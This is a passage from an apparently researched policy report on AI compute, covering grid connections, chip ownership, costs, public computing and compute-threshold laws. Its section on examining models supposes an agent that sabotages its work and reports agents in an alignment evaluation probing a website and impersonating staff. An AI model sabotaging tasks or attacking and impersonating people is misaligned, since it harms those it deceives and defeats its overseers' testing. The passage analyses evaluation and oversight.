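Data centres used slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to account for less than a tenth of the growth in demand to 2030. Where they cluster, however, they can use 20 to 30% of the local electricity. A country may therefore have ample power stations and fuel while a substation lacks the capacity to supply another customer. New power stations far away won't help unless someone also builds lines to carry the power.

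The Canadian province of Alberta is an extreme example. After the government invited data centres in, developers asked for 16 GW of connections, more than the province's peak demand. The grid operator then imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW.

The United States has about half the world's data-centre capacity. It also has cheap gas, which Kitson reports will supply around 60% of its data centres' electricity by 2030. Its main energy problem is connecting data centres to the grid, but demand in Texas and Virginia is so large that utilities also worry about having enough power stations.

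In China, chips limit AI capacity much more than electricity does. Coal will probably supply nearly half the electricity for its AI data centres in 2030. A national programme is moving computing to western China, and in 2025 officials registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Senior officials have warned of overinvestment, and developers have cancelled many projects.

The European Union wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Renewable sources should meet about 70% of its data centres' electricity needs by 2030, but industrial users pay around $150 per megawatt-hour on average. Generating power on site costs even more, at $190 to $300, because the gas is imported. This makes on-site generation a less attractive option for European developers waiting for a grid connection than for those in Texas.

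Developers in the Middle East plan almost 10 GW of data-centre capacity, roughly ten times what the region has now. A few very large projects make up most of this, so one cancellation could change the outlook. The region's war in 2026 also made physical security a serious concern, since attackers can target a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars much as they would a refinery.

### Who gets connected and who pays

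In 2026, grid rules became one of the main ways that American governments influence the construction of AI data centres. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to consider rules for connecting large loads to the grid. The commission promised in April 2026 to act by the end of June, according to Power Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*.

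On 18 June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large customers or change them, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* says that the operators had until 17 August to respond on five categories of reform, and that FERC may later extend its efforts to utilities elsewhere. The orders don't cover most of Texas, which has a separate grid and a very long queue for grid connections.

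Another dispute concerns data centres built beside power plants. FERC (2026) calls a customer "co-located" if it connects on the generator's side of the point where the plant meets the transmission system. The arrangement can save years, but the customer may still draw power from the grid when the plant fails, and other users don't want to pay for that backup. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic region, to write clear rules. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* reports that the new rules include a new non-firm service, and that FERC found PJM's existing rules for customers with their own generation unreasonable.

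The argument over cost starts with which grid works count as part of a data centre's connection. Under "shallow" charges, the data centre pays only for the line to the nearest suitable point on the grid, and other customers cover any upgrades it makes necessary further away through their bills. Under "deep" charges, the data centre pays for those upgrades too.

Residents fear that data centres will raise their electricity bills, and they also worry about noise, pollution and pressure on water supplies. Developers reply that a large, steady customer spreads the grid's fixed costs over more electricity and can lower everyone's rates. According to the IEA, prices may fall where there is spare capacity and rise where the utility has to build new plants and lines. AI data centres often seek power in areas already short of capacity, so the fear of higher bills seems well founded at many disputed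 sites.

Utilities worry about building infrastructure for data centres that never open. Even large cloud data centres use only about 75% of their connected capacity on average. In 24 American states, utilities or regulators have approved or proposed protections such as deposits, exit fees and minimum bills that last up to 20 years. Microsoft has promised to cover the cost of the electricity infrastructure its data centres need, and several rivals have signed a federal pledge to keep such costs off household bills. Firm legal guarantees are rarer. Georgia's legislature, for example, abandoned a bill that would have banned utilities from passing these costs on to consumers.

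These protections also favour the largest companies, because Microsoft can post a deposit and guarantee 20 years of bills far more easily than a start-up or a university. Large buyers still object to the terms at times. Howland (2026), in *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*, describes two filings with FERC in August. Microsoft argued that service agreements in Wisconsin failed to protect ratepayers, and the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to stop a data centre.

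Local opposition can block a project. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion, according to figures the IEA cites. Singapore halted new data centres nationally in 2019 and has since invited applications for a limited 200 megawatts. When AI shares fell sharply on 5 November 2026, Reuters reported that investors were worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. It is too early to tell whether the new Congress or state governments will affect how much companies build.

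Efficiency rules are milder. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year. A common measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness, the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Older sites score 1.5 to 1.7 and the best large ones 1.1 to 1.2. Reporting can embarrass wasteful operators or help utilities plan, but an operator that improves from 1.6 to 1.2 can also run a third more computing on the same grid connection.

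### Slower growth or different places

A refused grid connection can slow AI or just move it elsewhere, depending on what else is scarce. Chips are currently so hard to get that a company that loses one site will usually install them at another. The American building boom also suggests that capacity moves. The 21 very large AI sites tripled their capacity in 18 months, to more than 6 GW, despite the queues for grid connections. In Texas, most new capacity is going into new clusters, some of them far from cities and close to energy supplies.

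A company that moves a project may find that the next site is available later, costs more or is less reliable. If the $98 billion for the blocked American projects included chips, those projects amounted to about 2 GW, a tenth of the AI server capacity that the IEA expects the world to add each year by 2030. A few local refusals on that scale would delay particular companies but have little effect on the world's total AI capacity.

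That could change around 2028, when new memory factories open. Chip output can then grow quickly, while a developer who joins the queue for a grid connection today may still be waiting in the 2030s. If chip output outpaces new connections, electricity would limit AI as a whole, at least in the United States and Europe, and local bans would slow it more than they do now. The IEA expects energy bottlenecks to ease after 2030 as manufacturers and governments invest, so this period may be short.

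Even then, a shortage of power would limit the use of AI more than the training of any single model. Inference already uses most of AI's electricity. The 10^26 FLOP training run described earlier needed about 98 gigawatt-hours, or 0.02% of what data centres used in 2025. A developer short of power could still train its next model by raising prices or serving fewer users for a month.

Rules about prices and pollution will probably do little for safety, mainly because they don't depend on what a data centre is used for. A connection study estimates how many megawatts a site will draw and when, whether the site runs a video service or trains a dangerous model. Requiring a deposit or efficient cooling doesn't make the model any safer. A delay gives researchers and regulators more time, but only if the developer can't build as quickly somewhere else, perhaps in a country with weaker oversight.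 Because the rules favour rich companies, they may also leave fewer developers for a regulator to watch, but concentrate power among them.

Energy rules could still help a government that had its own safety rules. Outsiders already use power draw to help find large sites, and a government could make a grid connection conditional on inspections or on disclosure of who uses the chips. It would have to write those conditions separately, and it would have less leverage over a developer that needed the grid less because it had its own gas turbines.

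## Who can build, run and examine advanced AI

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and some leading laboratories own almost none of what they use. A university can adapt an existing model for a few hundred dollars but can't train a new frontier model. Governments that want to examine these models usually have to ask the developers for access.

### Who owns the chips

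Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI calculates that their combined share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had computing power equal to that of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's own chips, called TPUs, provided almost 4 million of those H100-equivalents, whereas the other four companies mostly bought chips from Nvidia.

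There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI has to infer who owns them. It first estimates how many chips each designer sold, mainly from the designer's revenue and average prices, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia's customers are the hardest to separate. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia tells investors that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it seldom says how much each one buys. Epoch AI therefore takes financial analysts' estimates for each company and checks them against that company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share at about 11%, but at that share Nvidia chips would have taken a smaller part of Meta's budget in 2025 than in 2024. This seemed unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%.

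The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* are a better guide to who controls chips than to who legally owns them. They credit a technology company with chips that outside investors may partly own, and count rented chips as the cloud provider's. They also include chips once the designer records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

Companies based in China owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. That share excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate of 660,000 would raise China's share to between 8% and 10%. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios about Europe's future with AI, puts China's share at 11.5% when measured by electricity instead of performance. That figure is higher mostly because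 of how much power Chinese chips need.

Europe has about 5% by the same project's estimate, but this figure counts all data centres in Europe, whoever owns them. A government can tax or inspect an American company's data centre on its territory without any say in which models run there. In early 2025, the United States hosted about three-quarters of the AI supercomputer capacity that researchers could identify, although their data covered only 10–20% of the world's total.

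Governments and universities used to own much more of the computing capacity, but the private sector's share grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public clusters also kept growing, but by a factor of 1.8 a year, compared with 2.7 for private ones.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use some of their parent companies' chips, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns most of the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each was using at the end of 2025. The last column is based on an assumed total of 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide.

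| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five laboratories together used about 38% of the estimated 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that this total is uncertain. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the estimate of 16 million assumes that chips take three months to start working. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running and the five laboratories used about half.

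The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how the parent company divides its chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which also serves outside customers. Meta needs many chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

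The leading laboratories' share of the world's compute is probably rising. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, which would give them about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, expects their share to grow faster, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid other buyers. On Epoch AI's numbers they would have just under half by the end of 2028, so the two forecasts are fairly close. Both assume that the growth continues to be funded.

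### What four activities cost

Training a frontier model, fine-tuning an open-weight one, serving a model to millions of people and running one privately require very different amounts of hardware. The table uses the cloud price from the earlier training example, $5.60 per H100 per hour. Prices have changed since then, but the rows differ by far more than any plausible error in the price.

| Activity | Hardware | Computing cost | Who is shut out |
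|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 H100s for a month | $390 million for the final run | Universities, most governments, nearly all companies |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model | 16 H100s for 2.5 hours | $220 per attempt | Very few organisations |
| Serving that model to 10 million people | 1,600 H100s all year | $80 million a year | Universities, charities, start-ups without rich backers |
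| Running a 900-billion-parameter model privately | 24 H100s | $1.2 million a year | Households and small organisations |
| Running a small model privately | A laptop | The laptop and its electricity | Almost nobody |

The first row understates the cost of becoming a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which around $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A competitor who learns which experiments worked can skip many of the others, so catching up costs less than leading. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive final run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

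Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen text, such as medical records or examples of a particular programming language. For 100 million tokens and a model with 70 billion parameters, the 6ND rule gives 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a two-millionth of the frontier run. Memory determines how many chips the job needs. The usual method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, which hold the weight, its latest correction and a record of past corrections. The total is 1.1 terabytes, the memory of 14 H100s, so the developer rents two eight-chip servers. Methods that need less memory freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts, can take far more computation because the model has to generate those attempts first.

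The third row assumes that each person gets ten 1,000-token answers a day. At 2N operations per token, that requires 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The chips achieve perhaps 10% of their top speed because they spend so much time reading weights from memory. The provider would need more chips for busy hours, and many more if its users ran agents. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). An S-1 is the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public.

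Kahn reports that Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the same six months, four times its serving cost. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving in 2025. Anthropic's two figures add up to $12.1 billion, but Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, cites a second-quarter compute cost of $5.6 billion from the same filing. Both totals can be right only if the first quarter cost more than the second, which would be odd for a company growing so fast, or if the $9.7 billion covers more than compute.

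A medium-sized company, a university department or a well-funded criminal group could afford to run a frontier-sized model if it had the weights. Cost therefore limits who can build the most capable models much more than who can run them once the weights are public or stolen.

### Dependence on cloud owners and lenders

Anthropic's filing describes in unusual detail what renting computing power involves. The company's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing AI products, own stakes in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic warns that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and may learn enough about its business to compete better against it. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns a rival laboratory.

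Suppliers influence AI developers mainly through their control over chips and computing power, rather than through votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mostly by strategic business partners. Even without a board seat, a supplier can delay a delivery or offer worse terms when a contract ends. Anthropic protects itself by using several suppliers. It spent years on software that moves work between four families of chips, which makes it easier to leave any one cloud. A smaller developer with a single supplier and no such software would be much more vulnerable to this pressure.

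Anthropic also plans to lease its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, and rent on the first leases will total $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic may still rely on its rivals for part of the financing, with $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, according to Forlini. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in half a year but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

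When an AI company rents chips, someone else has to buy them first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo promised $34.5 billion to a company created to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make the TPUs, will cover up to $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the debt.

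Broadcom's guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest and the unguaranteed portion 8.5%, though the difference overstates the guarantee's value because the guaranteed lenders also get repaid first. Google gives a similar guarantee for five data centres, whose developers borrowed about $15.2 billion. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That seems fair for a laboratory whose suppliers will guarantee its debts, but a newcomer without such a backer would probably pay at least 8.5%, if it could borrow at all.

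Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to pay it. It had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. Its computing commitments are $542–567 billion by Forlini's count, as much as $750 billion by Kahn's, and roughly $800 billion according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The totals probably differ because they include different leases. But some of the contracts run for 20 years, and Mowshowitz notes that the company has $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. The cash alone would cover more than three years of spending at that rate.

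A sharp fall in AI shares, like the one Reuters reported on 5 November, doesn't cancel signed leases, and Apollo's group has already committed its money. The next round of deals is more at risk because Broadcom is itself a chip company, so investors may start to doubt its guarantees just as they doubt Anthropic's revenue.

Such a downturn might slow the whole industry, but it would probably hurt weaker developers first. Laboratories with large cash reserves could take over chips that others can no longer afford, which would make the market more concentrated.

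### Public computing programmes

Several governments give researchers free or subsidised access to AI chips. The table compares the main programmes with Colossus 2, which has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger is right. Governments and operators announced the hardware figures in the years shown.

| Programme | Hardware | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, 2024 | The equivalent of a few thousand H100s | Under 1% |
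| UK AI Research Resource: Isambard-AI, 2025 | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | 0.5% |
| EU AI factories: JUPITER in Germany, 2025 | About 24,000 GH200 chips | 2% |
| India's AI Mission, 2025 | About 38,000 chips of several makes | About 3% |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 advanced chips | About 20% |

A GH200 counts as roughly one H100. The gigafactory row assumes Nvidia B200s, each counted as about 2.3 H100s. The Indian figure counts the average chip as one H100, which may overstate its computing power.

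The NAIRR pilot began in January 2024 as a pool of time on federal supercomputers and on machines that companies lent. Britain built its own cluster in Bristol and gives researchers time on it. India mostly pays private cloud companies so that start-ups and universities can rent a chip for less than a dollar an hour. The EU's AI factories are public supercomputing centres with support for start-ups, while its gigafactories are meant to combine public and private money to train very large models.

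Isambard-AI would need about 18 months, doing nothing else, to complete the 10^26 FLOP run that 100,000 H100s finish in 29 days, and in practice hundreds of projects share it. It has ample capacity for fine-tuning, studying how models work internally, or running large open-weight models, and public money probably does the most good when spent on this kind of work. A gigafactory could finish the run in about two weeks, so Europe could train a model of that size, but the years of experiments that come first would need separate funding.

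The gap is also likely to widen. In 2025 the UK government promised to expand its research computing 20-fold by 2030. If private clusters kept growing 2.7-fold a year, they would expand more than 140-fold in five years. Europe 2031 projects that Europe's share of the world's AI computing power will rise from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to about 5%, even though its capacity grows from 2 to 21 gigawatts.

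Europe 2031 argues that data centres also give a continent leverage, because foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut it off if it holds a meaningful share of the world's compute. This argument seems more convincing for chips that European organisations control than for chips that an American company keeps in Europe. These programmes also do not end countries' dependence on the supply chain, since most of them use American-designed chips.

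### What it takes to examine a model

An evaluator can test a chatbot by asking a question and scoring the answer. An agent may work for hours, call other software and fail in a way that shows up only after hundreds of steps, so each test costs more and the evaluator has to repeat it. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 tests of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a test, but most of the tasks were short by today's standards.

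Rare behaviour is much more expensive to find. Suppose an agent sabotages its work once in 1,000 runs. An evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a long task costs $50 to run, testing one scenario costs $150,000 and testing 20 costs $3 million, not counting the work of reading the results. Evaluators may have to repeat the tests for each new version of the model, and developers release new versions every few months, so even a well-funded evaluator has to leave some things untested.

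Three million dollars is a large sum for outsiders, but it is about 0.03% of what Anthropic reportedly spent on research computing and infrastructure in half a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best-funded government evaluator, has put its budget at £66 million a year, which is less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a day. The institute also has priority access to the national research computers. Congress gave the institute's American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests what agents can do, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but has used free model access and computing credits from them.

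Some useful evaluation needs only ordinary customer access. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026 and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The same page also reports that in October, agents in an alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data, but an evaluator who gives a capable agent internet access has to pay for containment as well as tokens.

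An evaluator can't run a closed model without its weights, so more chips wouldn't solve the hardest problem. Evaluators have to test the model on the developer's computers, and the developer decides which version to provide, when, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. An evaluator who gets a model a week before release has time for few long tasks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need to see a model's internal workings and documents describing how the developer built it. Developers reply that wider access makes the weights easier to steal, which is a real risk. One answer is for evaluators to work inside the company, and Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic intends to arrange this.

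Depending on developers can also affect what evaluators say in public. A group that embarrasses a developer may get later or narrower access to the next model, even if nobody makes a threat. Payment from a government removes part of that pressure, and a legal right to test the model would remove more, because the developer could no longer refuse access.

Any institute with two dozen H100s can run even a very large open-weight model without asking permission. It can also repeat another group's tests and change the weights to see which abilities the developer's safety training has hidden. Public clusters already have enough chips for this.

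### Does concentration make oversight easier?

A few companies are easier to regulate than thousands. If a few laboratories train all the most capable models, inspectors can learn how each one works and notice when something changes. The five hyperscalers are also few enough to supervise closely, and all are under American jurisdiction. Spreading the same chips among many small owners would make inspection and supervision harder and might intensify the race between developers.

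This argument is strongest for the training of frontier models. It is weaker for AI in general, because the five leading laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a stolen or open model can run on only a few chips. It is also much more useful to the US government than to others, because officials in Delhi or Brussels can find the same companies just as easily but have less power over them.

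The objection is that concentration gives the companies power as well as visibility. They can decide who rents chips and at what price, and which outsiders may study the models. They can also outbid any regulator for people who understand the technology. Users and other businesses who dislike a company's decisions have few alternatives when the only comparable models belong to four similar companies. A government may find concentration convenient because it can privately pressure a few executives more easily than a whole industry. Citizens might object to that as much as to corporate power.

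Arguments for concentration tend to overlook a financial problem. If a regulator found a dangerous flaw and ordered Anthropic to stop serving its models for six months, the company would still owe rent. Broadcom and Google might have to honour their guarantees, and lenders to half-built data centres would worry about repayment. Officials would know this when deciding whether to give the order. Banking regulators have a similar problem with banks whose failure would harm everyone else, so they require reserves and plans for an orderly closure. No comparable rules exist for AI laboratories.

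Concentration makes the leading developers easier to find but harder to restrain. Whether it helps oversight overall depends largely on the regulator. A regulator with its own experts, a legal right to test models and enough independence to stand by an expensive decision could do more with five large laboratories than with fifty small ones. Today's evaluators have small budgets and mostly have to negotiate access, so for now the companies probably gain more from concentration than their overseers do.

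## Laws that use training compute as a trigger

The European Union, California and New York use compute thresholds to decide which AI developers their rules for advanced models apply to. If training a model takes more than a set number of FLOP, its developer has duties that most software companies don't, such as assessing the model for severe risks and reporting serious incidents. At the chip price used earlier, the final training run costs about $39 million at the European threshold and $390 million at the American one.

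| Law | Line | Further test for the heaviest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |

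### Who counts, and what

Developers calculate their own training compute. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe both the hardware-based method and the 6ND estimate, and allow developers to use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%.

The compute total is cumulative. In the EU it includes pretraining (the long first run on general text), later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data. Tests of the finished model don't count, because they don't make it more capable. California's total similarly adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the original run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

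Outsiders can check these totals only roughly. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For models whose compute was already known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high. If a developer reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.5 × 10^25, its benchmark scores would probably not reveal the discrepancy, so a regulator would need the training records to be sure.

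The provisional text in Algolia's *AI Act* requires European developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. Developers reserve chips months ahead, so they usually know how large a training run will be before it begins. The regulator can therefore learn about a model before it exists, which would be impossible if the law relied on tests of the finished model. California's law also covers developers that are still training their models, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

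### What the EU requires

The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more compute than this and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models ("providers" in the Act) must document how the models work, publish a summary of the training data and follow EU copyright law.

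The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The provider must then evaluate the model, test whether people can make it misbehave, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025).

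A provider can argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt from these duties despite its size. The Commission can also impose them on a smaller model after considering factors such as its abilities and number of users. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider that disagrees with a designation ask for a reassessment after six months, and requires a public list of systemic-risk models.

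The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office couldn't enforce them for another year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can now restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

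### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well above the general-purpose threshold and 16% below the systemic-risk threshold. The permitted error of 30% is larger than that gap, so the developer can't be certain which side of the systemic-risk threshold the model is on and would be wise to contact the AI Office.

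The developer then uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. Generating the model's attempts takes 2N FLOP per token and training on them takes another 6N, so each token takes 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP and 2 trillion tokens take 3.2 × 10^24. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after pretraining as work on the same model, so the total is now 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP and the systemic-risk duties apply. The model passes the threshold halfway through the reinforcement learning. But if the developer planned this stage from the start, it knew much earlier that the model would pass the threshold, and it may have had to notify the Commission before pretraining began.

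Next, a medical software company fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of its own text, using 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, the threshold is about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 32,000 times what the company used. To reach it, the company would have to train on 3.2 trillion tokens, which would cost about $15 million in rented chip time.

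If the company does not know how much compute the original developer used, it can instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model.

The one-third rule exempts almost every business that adapts a model, as the Commission intended. But it is a poor measure of how much a change affects risk, because a small amount of fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training. Even when a company exceeds the threshold, the Commission asks it to document only the modification.

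### From a federal order to state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, along with the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. The order also set a reporting threshold for large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP, came out a month later.

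California had meanwhile tried to go further with its SB 1047 bill. According to the California Assembly, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning them. The cost test would have loosened the rule over time. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the pace described earlier, a training run that costs $390 million today will cost less than $100 million in four or five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

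A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of such a risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, includes contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, and escaping the developer's control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

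Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law before it took effect. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in total. The amended version covers companies based on revenue instead and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Companies that only host another developer's model or build products on it are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

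Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, also based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress has not enacted a training-compute threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its requirements vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte said the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models", which could describe a test based on revenue, compute or both.

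An earlier draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan could have made the states' thresholds short-lived. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The news site Transformer reported in December that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in force, as would the two other main proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three is law, and their definitions of who is covered may still change.

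### How many models are above each line

No complete count of models above the compute thresholds exists for late 2026. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train and another 22 that might have. Only two were above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. At least 324 models were above the EU's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

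Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its more cautious scenario and 80 in its most aggressive one. Its central projection for 2030 was 235, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528.

The same projection suggests that, very roughly, 80 models are now above the European threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to grow 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half, so the number of models above 10^26 should trail the number above 10^25 by about that long. The figures fit this pattern so far, with 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 and a projected 30 above 10^26 a year and a half later. The estimate leaves out separate fine-tuned versions, of which there are far more.

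When EU legislators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in late 2023, only a handful of models had passed it. It now covers models well behind the frontier. The Commission can raise it without new legislation, but each increase would free some developers from duties they already have.

### Better algorithms

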